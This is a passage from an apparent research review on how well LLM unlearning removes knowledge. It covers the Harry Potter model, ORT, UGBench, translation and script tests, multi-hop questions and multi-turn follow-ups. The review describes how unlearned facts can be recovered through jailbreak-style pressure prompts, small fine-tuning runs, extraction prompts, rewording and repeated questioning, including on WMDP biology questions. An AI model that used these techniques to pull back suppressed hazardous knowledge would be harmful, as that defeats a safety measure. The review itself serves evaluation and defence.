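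The most likely explanation is the grading. Eldan and Russinovich checked the final model's completions by hand, while Lynch and colleagues relied on a later version of GPT-4. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) suggests that such a grader would flag too many answers as leaks. To and Le tried the original grading instructions with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, on 50 questions about Harry Potter, and only 28% of the answers it flagged were real leaks. A larger model should do better, but it would probably still flag too many answers.

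The original Llama 2's score also fits this explanation. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model's Familiarity was 77% lower than the original's, which puts the original at about 0.39, compared with 0.290 in the first study. Both models therefore scored 0.08 to 0.10 higher in the second study, roughly as expected if the grader gave completions undeserved credit. Neither group confirms this, and differences in the prompts or in the length of the completions, which Lynch and colleagues stopped after 20 tokens, may have contributed.

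Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on the eight tests, reported a third measurement in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They trained their own version of the Harry Potter model and got different figures again.

| Study | Original Llama 2 | Unlearned model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Russinovich | 0.290 | 0.007 | 98% |
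| Lynch and colleagues | about 0.39 | 0.09 | 77% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (re-created model) | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |

The original Llama 2 was the same in all these studies, yet its highest Familiarity score was nearly double its lowest. A Familiarity score therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same study.

### Attempts to raise the Familiarity score

**Other languages.** Fine-tuning in English does not always carry over to other languages, so Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian. The original and unlearned models both scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. Lynch and colleagues take this as a sign that the forgetting carries over, but caution that Llama 2 performed too poorly in these languages for a firm conclusion.

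**Pressure prompts.** Two prompts modelled on known jailbreaks raised the unlearned model's score modestly and narrowed the gap with the original.

Lynch and colleagues also put Harry Potter text before each prompt to see whether it would bring back knowledge that the text itself did not contain. They used the first few lines of the first novel, a one-paragraph summary or a three-paragraph summary. The unlearned model's score rose, and the gap narrowed again. Some of this increase may come from copying. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the longer one mentions Dumbledore, Voldemort, Hogwarts and Muggles, any of which the model could have copied into a completion. If the grader saw only the original prompt, without the added text, it would have counted a copied name as remembered.

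Sheshadri and colleagues ran similar tests on their re-created model and published these scores:

| Prompts | Original Llama 2 | Re-created unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.533 | 0.044 |
| In Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 |
| With pressure | 0.463 | 0.059 |
| With a summary | 0.575 | 0.071 |
| With text from the books | 0.705 | 0.037 |

Pressure and summaries raised the unlearned model's score a little, while text from the books did not. The score never reached 13% of the original model's, so the forgetting was fairly robust by this measure. In the same table, the original Llama 2 scored higher in Spanish than in English. Lynch and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason not to rely on small differences in Familiarity.

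To and Le found that persistent, automated prompting raised the share of prompts that drew a correct Harry Potter reference from 0% to 8.4% in a re-created model based on Llama 2 7B, and from 22.7% to 67.3% in one based on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both the unlearned model and the original on five-sentence excerpts from the first three novels. To imitate an attacker with little computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights on a single processor. They used 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the full series. After training on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model scored close to what the original had scored before fine-tuning, but still below the original fine-tuned on the same sentences.

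It is hard to tell how much of this was old knowledge returning. The prompts draw on all seven novels and the excerpts on only three, so some of the recovered details may have come from the other four books. But a completion gets the top score for any name unique to the series, and 8,000 sentences from the early novels must mention most of the main characters repeatedly. To separate relearning from ordinary learning, the researchers would have needed to give the same excerpts to a model that had never been trained on the books.

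### Pretending to forget, and forgetting too much

Unlearning is worthwhile only if it works better than asking the model to feign ignorance. Lynch and colleagues therefore told both the original Llama 2 and the unlearned model to behave as though they knew nothing about Harry Potter. The instruction lowered the original model's Familiarity, though not to the unlearned model's level, and had almost no effect on the unlearned model. Unlearning thus worked better than prompting, at least with the two prompts they tried. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter*, however, reports that simple prompts can give results comparable to fine-tuning.

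An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so any drop it causes in the familiarity score is suppression. The score can therefore fall considerably while the model retains all its knowledge. Shostack saw the same thing with GPT-4, which certainly had knowledge of the books. He asked it to act like a model trained to forget them and then to tell him about "he who shall not be named". In two attempts, its answers contained nothing about the character.

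The final Familiarity test measured damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects, which Eldan and Russinovich had not checked. Lynch and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 45 questions about the making of the Harry Potter films, 49 about English mythology, and 50 each about *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The unlearned model scored lower than the original on four of the five subjects and the same on the fifth. The subjects with significant losses included English mythology and the films.

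Each subject had 50 questions or fewer, so the size of each loss is uncertain, but the direction is fairly consistent. None of this knowledge depends on having read the novels, and even the questions about the films were written to require no knowledge of the novels, so a model retrained without them would have kept it. Unlearning therefore removed knowledge that it should have preserved, and the trivia questions suggest that it also left many of the targeted facts in place.

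### Trivia about the books

Lynch and colleagues suspected that the Familiarity metric overstated how much the model had forgotten. A completion gets full marks only if it contains something specific to Harry Potter, usually a name or an invented term, and the method trains the model to avoid those words. A model could keep every fact and still get a low score by never using them. To test for facts more directly, they used GPT-4 to create 1,239 trivia questions and asked them in two formats.

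In the two-choice format, the model sees a correct and a false answer in random order and replies with "A" or "B". Each question has an easy version and a hard one, which differ only in the false answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Easy false answer | Hard false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Harry's owl called? | Hedwig | Garfield | Errol |
| Who teaches Potions when Harry arrives? | Severus Snape | Professor Charles Xavier | Professor McGonagall |
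| What position does Harry play in Quidditch? | Seeker | Goalkeeper | Chaser |

The models differed widely in Familiarity but only slightly here. Lynch and colleagues think the format is part of the reason, since a model can answer "A" without writing any words from the books.

A model that had never encountered Harry Potter could often answer the easy version by ruling out the wrong option, since Garfield is a cartoon cat and Charles Xavier leads the X-Men. The hard version is a better test of what the model knows about the books. Errol is also an owl in the novels, so choosing between him and Hedwig requires knowing which one is Harry's.

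In the short-answer format, the model gets the same question with no options and replies in one sentence, which GPT-4 marks as correct or incorrect. The unlearned model outscored the original in this format. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught it anything about Harry Potter, so its higher score probably reflects chance, errors in GPT-4's marking or a difference in how the two models phrase their answers. On 1,239 questions, chance can move a score by nearly three percentage points in either direction. Even a tie would be a poor result, because unlearning was supposed to make the model forget the books.

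The model's trivia answers also count against the idea that it merely avoids certain words, since it has to write "Hedwig" to answer the question about the owl. If avoiding words explained the low Familiarity scores, the short answers should have suffered as well. A better explanation, which Lynch and colleagues mention, is that the method trained the model on continuing text about Harry Potter, while trivia requires it to answer questions. The Familiarity score mostly tests the behaviour that the training changed, so it is a reasonable measure of whether the model will write more Harry Potter but a poor measure of whether it still knows who Hedwig is.

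Lynch and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original Llama 2, not with a model retrained without the novels. In its defence, a retrained model could also have learned much of their trivia from Wikipedia. Eldan and Russinovich had defended their own model's leaks in the same way. But they also described the original model as knowing the novels in great detail. If the novels had contributed much to its trivia score, removing what it learned from them should have lowered that score noticeably. Either the novels had contributed little, which makes this trivia a weak test of forgetting, or the knowledge was still there.

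### Reading the answers from inside the model

Lynch and colleagues also looked for the answers to the two-choice questions in the models' activations. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct option from the activations at the last token of the question. On the easy questions, the probes were equally accurate on both models, and significantly more accurate than the original Llama 2's own replies. On the hard questions, the probes did somewhat worse on the unlearned model than on the original, but on both models they were still more accurate than the original's replies.

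A linear probe learns from labelled answers, so it may pick up a pattern the model doesn't use. To reduce this risk, Lynch and colleagues also used Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction in the activations along which a statement and its opposite get opposite values. It needs labels only at the end, to tell which side means "true". On the easy questions, it again gave similar results for the two models, though it failed badly at some layers of the unlearned model. On the hard questions, it barely matched the models' own replies and varied from layer to layer.

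The equal scores on easy questions are the most quoted of these results, but the questions may be too easy to test knowledge of Harry Potter. A probe could learn to tell "Hedwig" from "Garfield" because Garfield plainly belongs to something else, and it might do so even on a model that was never trained on Rowling's books. This is less likely with the hard questions. On those, the linear probes found a small loss of information in the unlearned model, but enough remained for them to pick the right answer more often than the original Llama 2 did when asked.

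## How much comes back when the question is reworded or reformatted?

On average, changing the form of the answer brings back much more of the unlearned knowledge than rewording the question does. Models that have apparently lost a fact can often still pick it from a list or spell it out letter by letter. Some results that seem to show forgotten facts returning come from unlearning methods that had barely removed them.

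Tests of the Harry Potter model could not separate these effects because their completions and trivia questions covered different facts. A controlled comparison must keep the fact fixed and change only how the question or answer expresses it.

### The same facts in different formats

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* introduces ORT, a test set that adapts RWKU's questions into four formats. A direct question might ask when Stephen King was born, and a fill-in-the-blank question might give a sentence about his birth with the year left out. A multiple-choice question asks for the letter of the right option. The fourth format is a direct question that the model must answer one character at a time.

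Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash converted the direct questions into spelled-out ones and the fill-in-the-blank questions into multiple-choice ones. The two formats in each pair therefore test the same facts, with 2,879 questions per format in one pair and 3,268 in the other. Direct and multiple-choice questions are not matched, so a gap between their scores may partly reflect differences in the facts tested.

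The experiments used the openly available models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each run trained a model to forget one person, and the results are averages over the first 100 of ORT's 200 people. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about the person, while refusal tuning used questions paired with refusals. The fourth method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

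The table shows how much of Llama 3's original answer probability each method removed, with matched formats side by side.

| Method | Direct question | Spelled-out answer | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 15% | 49% | 20% |
| NPO | 47% | 17% | 53% | 20% |
| Refusal tuning | 58% | 19% | 34% | 6% |
| DPO | 49% | 12% | 27% | 4% |

For direct questions, gradient ascent lowered the average answer probability from 46% to 27%. When the model had to spell out the same answers, the probability fell only from 42% to 36%.

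Guessing explains part of the gap for multiple choice. If the questions have four options, a model that knows nothing gives the right letter a probability of about 25%. Llama 3 started at 71%, so unlearning could have removed at most 65% of that probability. Gradient ascent achieved about 31% of this maximum, and refusal tuning about 9%. Both figures are still well below those for filling in the blank. The gap is similar for spelled-out answers, which are much harder to guess.

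### Two ways that forgetting fails to carry over

One of the two patterns the paper identifies in these results is that forgetting does not transfer between task formats. Refusal tuning and DPO train the model on questions, and their effect weakens as the task looks less like a question. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for King's birth year may still supply the year when given an incomplete sentence to finish.

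Gradient ascent and NPO largely avoid this problem because they train on ordinary text. They work about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but they have trouble when the answer uses tokens that training never suppressed. Training can make "1947" less likely in text about Stephen King without affecting the letter "A", even when "A" is the label for 1947 in a multiple-choice question. The same thing happens when the model spells out an answer, because "author" may be a single token in ordinary text but its letters are separate tokens when spelled out.

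A faint memory might be enough to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice question, but to spell out an answer the model has to produce it. Gradient ascent was even less effective on spelled-out answers, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the model only recognises the right choice.

Some of the apparent forgetting was general damage, however. Refusal tuning removed 58% of the answer probability for direct questions about the forgotten people, but it also removed 48% for direct questions in the retain set. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions. Subtracting the retain set's loss from the forget set's gives a rough measure of how much forgetting was specific to the target:

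| Extra loss on the forget set, in percentage points | Direct question | Spelled-out answer | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| NPO | 40 | 12 | 32 | 13 |
| Refusal tuning | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 16 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Forgetting still depends on how the question is worded or formatted after this correction. For gradient ascent and NPO, the targeted loss shrinks by more than half in each matched pair. Refusal tuning produces little targeted forgetting in any format.

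The correction matters even more for Mistral. NPO removed 80% of its answer probability for spelled-out answers, but it also removed 72% on the retain set, so the drop mainly reflects damage to the model's ability to spell out answers, not transfer of the unlearning. On multiple choice, gradient ascent removed only 3% and NPO only 4%.

Test format can also hide damage to general knowledge. Refusal tuning and DPO hardly changed Llama 3's scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, but they significantly lowered its score on TriviaQA, which requires written answers.

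Even within multiple choice, the result can depend on whether researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or those of the full answer texts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that further training restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but there was no similar recovery when they scored answer texts. ORT scores the letters, which are the tokens that unlearning is least likely to have suppressed.

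ORT has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't show how close any method came to true forgetting. It also changes the task more than it changes the wording. UGBench, from Wang and colleagues, addresses both problems.

### Thirteen methods on reworded questions

UGBench compares 13 methods. Nine are versions of gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone or with one of two terms that protect the retain set. The others are:

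- the reduced Harry Potter method, which has no dictionary
- task vectors, which subtract the weight changes that come from training further on the forget set
- ULD, which subtracts the logits of an assistant model trained to remember the forget set and forget the rest
- a prompt that tells the model to act as if it had never known the subject.

TOFU includes reworded versions of its questions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword a separate set of Harry Potter questions. The table gives length-corrected answer probabilities for Llama 2 7B after it was supposed to forget 5% of TOFU, or 200 questions. The gradient ascent, NPO and DPO results are for the versions without a retain-set term.

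| Model or method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 15% | 12% |
| Reduced Harry Potter method | 81% | 53% |
| Task vectors | 79% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 60% |
| NPO | 84% | 61% |
| Prompt | 90% | 64% |
| ULD | 98% | 64% |
| DPO | 92% | 69% |

The reduced Harry Potter method had the lowest probability of the 13 methods on reworded questions, at 53%, but that is still more than four times the retrained model's 12%. Wang and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that forgetting generalises poorly, but this method had largely failed to make the model forget even the original questions.

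For every method in the table, the model was also less likely to give the original answer when the question was reworded, so on average rewording did not bring answers back. This is probably because the model had learned TOFU's exact questions and answers through fine-tuning, so unfamiliar wording would make the memorised answer less likely even without unlearning. UGBench doesn't report the model's scores before unlearning, which would show how large this effect is.

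The averages can hide individual failures. In one example, ULD was used to make a model forget that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was known for French literature. The model said he was known for travelogues when asked in the original wording, but it gave the right answer when asked for which genre he was "best recognized".

### Weak forgetting or poor generalisation?

To tell the two apart, researchers need scores from the original, unlearned and retrained models on each wording. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, combine them in a measure called residual access:

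$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Each $p$ is a model's average answer probability. An $R$ of 1 means the unlearned model still does as well as the original, and an $R$ of 0 means it matches the retrained model. Calculating $R$ separately for each wording accounts for the original model doing worse on some questions than others.

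In an invented example, the original model gives the answer a probability of 90% on the original wording and 70% on a reworded question, while the retrained model gives it 10% on both. If unlearning lowers the original model's probabilities to 74% and 58%, $R$ is 0.8 for both wordings, so unlearning has removed little of the knowledge, but the same share for both. If unlearning lowers them to 14% and 40%, $R$ is 0.05 and 0.5, so the forgetting has not generalised to the reworded question.

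UGBench's TOFU results allow a rough version of this calculation. The original model's scores are missing, but ULD's scores can stand in for them. After ULD, models still scored 98% on the original questions, about what they score on questions they should remember. On that assumption, the reduced Harry Potter method has an $R$ of about 0.79 on both wordings. A version of DPO that also forgot very little has an $R$ of 0.81 on the original wording and 0.70 on the reworded one. Neither estimate suggests that rewording undid the forgetting.

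The Harry Potter questions give a similar result. The prompt hardly affected Llama 2's answers to them, leaving probabilities of 99.7% on the original wording and 94.8% on the reworded one. Using those scores as the stand-in gives the reduced method an $R$ of 0.67 and 0.68. These rough estimates suggest that UGBench's main results for this method show weak forgetting rather than poor generalisation.

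Another UGBench experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues used seven existing methods to make it forget a set of facts, then asked the original questions, reworded versions and questions that needed one more step of inference. Rewording changed the answer probability by less than five percentage points in either direction. The extra step raised it by 13 to 20 points. There are no scores from before unlearning, so some of that difference may have existed already.

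UGBench also tests aliases and reversed relations, such as asking for Prince William's father after the model has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is. These tests use a smaller model, Phi-1.3B, and facts from ZsRE, a question set researchers often use to test knowledge editing.

| Answer probability | Alias | Reversed relation | One-step inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 17% | 17% | 19% |
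| Reduced Harry Potter method | 84% | 86% | 95% |
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| NPO | 83% | 69% | 93% |
| ULD | 81% | 55% | 68% |
| Prompt | 49% | 78% | 68% |

Nearly all these probabilities are far above the retrained model's. But there are no matching scores for the questions used in unlearning, so these results also don't show whether the forgetting was weak or generalised poorly.

### Comparing methods after equal forgetting

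Wang and colleagues adjusted their methods to have similar effects on general performance, so the amount of forgetting could vary. Skow and colleagues trained each method until it had closed at least 95% of the gap between the original and retrained models in the language used for unlearning. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) also compares methods at similar levels of forgetting. Without such a control, a method may appear to generalise well because it has damaged the whole model, or badly because its training stopped too early.

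Skow and colleagues worked with 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on invented facts in one language, unlearned the facts in that language and then tested the models in other languages. The table shows how much of the gap each method removed on average. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not compare the model with the original model, and GradDiff is gradient ascent with a term that protects the retain set.

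| Method | Language used for unlearning | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Translating only the question had a modest effect, but translating the answer too had a much larger one for RMU, which left 75% of the original gap in the worst language. This fits ORT's finding that forgetting often fails when the answer uses different tokens. GradDiff is an exception, as its 111% means it pushed the answer probability below the retrained model's.

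The figures for translated answers should be read with some caution because the models had learned much less in those languages to begin with. Fine-tuning raised the answer probability by an average of 82 percentage points in the original language, but by only 9 when both question and answer were in another language. Even a small probability left after unlearning can therefore be a large share of that smaller increase.

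Changing only the script of a question can defeat unlearning. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model forget an author's genre using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, with answers in Hindi's usual script. The probability of the answer fell from 54% to less than 0.1% when a question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 98% to 96% when the same question was in the usual script. The method had almost eliminated the answer for the form it trained on, so weak forgetting can't explain the difference.

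Smaller changes within English matter too. In another example from Skow and colleagues, an unlearned model had to name an author from a place and date of birth. The answer's probability was 83% when the prompt began "Tell me" and put the place first, and 62% when it began "What is" and put the date first. There are no figures from before unlearning for this example, so the "Tell me" wording may also have produced a higher probability in the original model. Of the 25 types of rewording that Skow and colleagues tested, changes to modal verbs (words such as "can" and "might") left the correct answers most accessible in all three model families.

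### Five kinds of prompt in 2026

Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for making Llama 3.2 3B forget 400 TOFU questions. They used 11 prompts for each question, which gave 4,400 answers per model.

| Type | Prompts per question | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | The TOFU question, unchanged |
| Paraphrase | 1 | The same question in different words |
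| Indirect | 3 | "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa." |
| Clue | 3 | A request to complete a shortened version of the question |
| Extraction | 3 | A request to reproduce the exact answer from memory |

They measured exact recovery as the share of responses that contained the correct answer or a known alias, and partial recovery with ROUGE. The table also gives the answer probability on the original questions, which shows how much each method had made the model forget before the wording changed. PDU limits how much unlearning may harm performance on the retain set. Cascade, Yu and colleagues' own method, suppresses activations associated with the forget set and lowers the probability of its answers.

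| Model or method | Answer probability, original question | Average ROUGE, all five types | Exact recovery, all five types | Exact recovery, extraction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.445 | 9.3% | 17.8% |
| Retrained model | 12% | 0.304 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| SimNPO | 88% | 0.414 | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| PDU | 44% | 0.230 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| RMU | 25% | 0.288 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| NPO | 23% | 0.268 | 0% | 0% |
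| Cascade | 16% | 0.043 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The SimNPO model leaked the most, but it had barely forgotten the original questions. The models unlearned with other methods had forgotten much more, and their average ROUGE scores were below the retrained model's. NPO's results differ especially from those in UGBench, where it left an answer probability of 84% on the original TOFU questions. In Yu and colleagues' setup it left 23%, and none of the model's 4,400 responses contained an exact answer. This stronger forgetting came with a drop in NPO's general performance score from 0.67 to 0.57.

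This is good evidence that some methods resist these particular prompts, but the test is less demanding than it looks because five of the 11 prompts contain the entire original question and two more contain its first three-quarters. The three indirect prompts use different wording but never ask for the specific fact. Only one prompt is a straightforward rewording, so a method that depended heavily on the original wording could still do well on average.

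Low ROUGE scores can also come from refusals. Cascade often replies that it can't answer, which helps explain why it scores 0.043 when even the retrained model scores 0.304. Yu and colleagues compared it with a refusal-tuned model that scored only 0.034 on the original questions but still gave the correct answers a probability of 79%. Cascade gave them a probability of 16%, much closer to the retrained model's 12%, so it did more than learn to refuse.

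Changing the prompt recovered some individual facts. When asked directly for the name of Tae-ho Park, an invented author from Seoul, the RMU model responded that details were unavailable, but it gave his name when the prompt asked for the exact answer as a test of memorisation. Cascade failed on the same prompt. Rewording can also make a model miss a fact it can otherwise produce. The original model correctly identified another author, Rajeev Majumdar, when asked directly, but answered "Agatha Christie" to the memorisation prompt.

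Methods that intervene while the model is running can also withstand rewording well. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses a gate to detect questions about the forget set and changes the model's activations in response. On Llama 3.2 1B, its results were identical for original and paraphrased TOFU questions. *ICCU* (2026) uses a multilingual model to identify a question's topic and instructs the language model to refuse when appropriate. Refusal rates stayed high for both paraphrased and translated questions, while a comparison classifier handled paraphrases well but did much worse in other languages. Neither approach needs to remove the knowledge from the weights, so the protection depends on the gate staying in place.

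## What about questions that reach the fact indirectly?

In the most detailed test so far, unlearned models answered indirect questions correctly more often than direct ones. A model that no longer names Stephen King when asked who wrote *The Shining* may still name him when asked who wrote the book about Jack Torrance. Telling a model that its first answer was wrong can also bring out knowledge it seemed to have lost. Some indirect answers are hard to judge, though, because the model may have inferred them from facts its developers want it to keep.

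### Questions built from the model's own knowledge

Wang and colleagues gave no scores from before unlearning for the alias and one-step questions in UGBench. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, avoid this problem by questioning the original model first. They choose a subject, such as Stephen King, and ask the model about topics such as his work, his connections and lesser-known details. A language model then breaks the answers into three-part facts, such as "Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*".

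Each new name in those facts becomes the subject of further questions, and the linked facts form a graph. To keep the graph manageable, each round adds fewer names than the one before. For the famous people in RWKU, the graph had about 58 entries at a depth of one step and 141 at three. The original model also picks out aliases, such as "Stephen Edwin King", and rates how relevant each fact is to King. These ratings determine what unlearning him should erase.

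Each path through the graph then becomes a question. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" needs one fact, "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" needs two, and "Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" needs three. To answer the last one with "Tabitha King", the model has to identify Stephen King without naming him.

Shah and colleagues tested 12 versions of six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test keyword replacement, and the most similar method they tested was task vectors, which also relies on a reinforced model. The table shows the share of correct answers. For gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, it gives results for the versions without a retain-set term.

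| Model or method | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| ULD | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| Prompt | 14.7% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 22.1% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Task vectors | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The original model did worse as the questions got longer, but all 12 unlearned models did better. On average they kept about 20% of the original model's score on one-fact questions and 40% on three-fact questions.

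This is surprising, because a longer question relies on several linked facts, and losing any one of them should make it harder to answer. Unlearning also reduced accuracy on facts one step away from the target, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is, from 99% to an average of 62%.

Two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, showed the same pattern, as did a version of the test based on TOFU. But the results in the table come from six people at most, because each run unlearned 1% of the subjects, which for RWKU means two people, and Shah and colleagues averaged three runs.

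Aliases made much less difference. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate name in two-fact questions with an alias, the average score rose from 27.0% to 29.4%. It rose in all 12 versions, while the original model's score barely changed. Prompting the models to work through the question step by step had almost no effect.

Shah and colleagues also adapted their test to MUSE's Harry Potter books. A gradient-ascent model that scored zero on MUSE's own questions about the books answered 9% of one-fact questions correctly, 21% of two-fact questions and 26% of three-fact questions. The zero is poor evidence of forgetting, because the model also scored zero on MUSE's questions about material it should have retained. In Shah and colleagues' test, it got 66% of the neighbouring facts right. The two tests evidently differ in more than the number of facts per question, so the rise from 9%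 to 26% within one test is better evidence of the effect of adding facts.

### A different route through the layers

Shah and colleagues suggest that direct and indirect questions depend on different parts of the network. They investigated this with Patchscopes, a technique for turning activations into words. They took each layer's activation at the end of a question and inserted it in place of "X" in a prompt containing "cat is cat, table is table" and ending "X is". The model's next words indicate what the activation represented at that layer.

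When the question named *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. When it named Jack Torrance instead, *The Shining* appeared within the first 11 of the model's 32 layers, and King appeared later. After unlearning, the direct question almost never led to King, but the indirect one still led to *The Shining* and then to King. Unlearning may disrupt the usual route to the answer while leaving a later one intact.

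This evidence comes mainly from a single example, and Shah and colleagues present it as qualitative. They place the second stage in layers 12 to 32, which also include many of the middle layers, so the two routes may overlap.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned a direct link between Torrance and King, since many articles mention both. The "two-fact" question would then need only one fact, which unlearning might never have targeted. The appearance of *The Shining* in the early layers is evidence against this explanation, but only for the one question examined.

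### Sentences that standard measures miss

Much of what a model learns from a novel can't be reduced to a question with one right answer, so *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whole sentences. It tests whether the usual measures of forgetting give the same result on the forget set and on related text.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published too late to be in Llama 3's original training data. They scored the fan fiction with Shi and colleagues' measure of whether a model trained on a text. They also computed an embedding for each sentence by averaging the model's last-layer activations. The further a fan-fiction sentence's embedding was from those of the novel's sentences, the less forgotten the sentence appeared.

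The result may be correct, although Jia and colleagues treat it as a failure of the measure. The model had trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would also have trained on the fan fiction, so the measure should detect it.

Their main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences. They train a reinforced model on the forget set. Starting from continuations of forget-set sentences, they repeatedly rephrase the text, favouring words that the reinforced model finds likely and steering the embedding away from the forget set. They keep a sentence $x$ only if

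$$P_{\text{reinforced}}(x) - P_{\text{original}}(x) > \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ comes from the increases seen on the forget set itself. Keyword-replacement unlearning makes a similar comparison word by word. Each sentence must also be fluent and lie far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set, at 1.5 times the typical distance.

The generated sentences are distant in embedding space but may still use similar words. When Jia and colleagues grouped the novel's sentences by the words they contain, 87% of the generated sentences fell into the five largest groups.

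They applied NPO and RMU to three models and three forget sets, producing 18 unlearned models, and scored each with seven measures. In 77 of the 126 comparisons, the average scores for the forget set and the generated sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. The generated sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of those cases and more forgotten in nine. The novel accounted for 38 of the 77 differences, a biology forget set for 22, and toxic comments for 17, out of 42 comparisons each.

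Requiring a greater distance widened the gap for most measures, so a good score on the forget set is clearly weak evidence about more distant text. It is less certain whether that text reveals retained knowledge, because Jia and colleagues give no scores from a model that never trained on the forget set. Text that a model helped to write also tends to be predictable to that model, and several of the measures could register that predictability as memory.

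### Asking again, or asking later in a conversation

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether ordinary follow-ups bring back unlearned knowledge. They used Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions as the target.

In one test, models were told that their answer was wrong and had to choose from the other three options. The table shows how often the second choice was right after a wrong first one, and how often models changed a wrong answer when they were told it was wrong but could still repeat it. The MMLU column shows general knowledge.

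| Model | First answer right | Second choice right | Changed a wrong answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67% | 49% | 100% | 57% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25% | 68% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama, NPO | 25% | 60% | 99% | 28% |
| Llama, RMU | 27% | 37% | 18% | 55% |
| Zephyr, original | 63% | 51% | 97% | 55% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25% | 62% | 99% | 24% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25% | 59% | 59% | 23% |
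| Zephyr, RMU | 32% | 35% | 33% | 54% |
| Guessing | 25% | 33% | – | 25% |

After gradient ascent or NPO, the models' first answers were no better than guesses, but their second choices were right about 60% of the time or more, a higher rate than the original models'. One reason is that the original models got second chances only on questions that were hard for them, while the unlearned models also got them on questions they could answer before unlearning.

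Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it some information, so Pan and Wang also tried just asking it to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 25% to 41% for the Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent and to 48% for the one unlearned with NPO. The equivalent Zephyr models gained at most four percentage points.

These models' MMLU scores were also close to chance, so unlearning had damaged their ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, not just biology. Their second choices show that the models retained much of their biology knowledge, but their first answers are poor evidence that the method had selectively suppressed it.

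RMU did much better on MMLU and resisted follow-ups, but partly because it ignored them. The Llama version changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. Pan and Wang found a similar trade-off when they raised the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO. Stronger unlearning reduced recovery, but the models increasingly repeated their first answers whatever the user told them. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than deeper forgetting.

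They also asked five questions, with feedback on the answers, before the final one, but this had a smaller effect. One NPO version of Llama rose from 26% to 33% after five multiple-choice biology questions and by about the same amount after five on sociology, so the subject hardly mattered for that model. A matching version of Zephyr rose from 25% to 35% after biology questions but only to 26% after sociology. Some of the improvement is the usual benefit of seeing earlier examples, since the original Llama also rose from 67% to 74% after the biology questions.

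With RMU, discussing the forgotten subject made the model's later answers worse. After five biology questions, the Llama version's MMLU score fell from 55% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing, whereas five sociology questions raised it to 61%. A user who mentioned biology would therefore get much worse answers about history or law.

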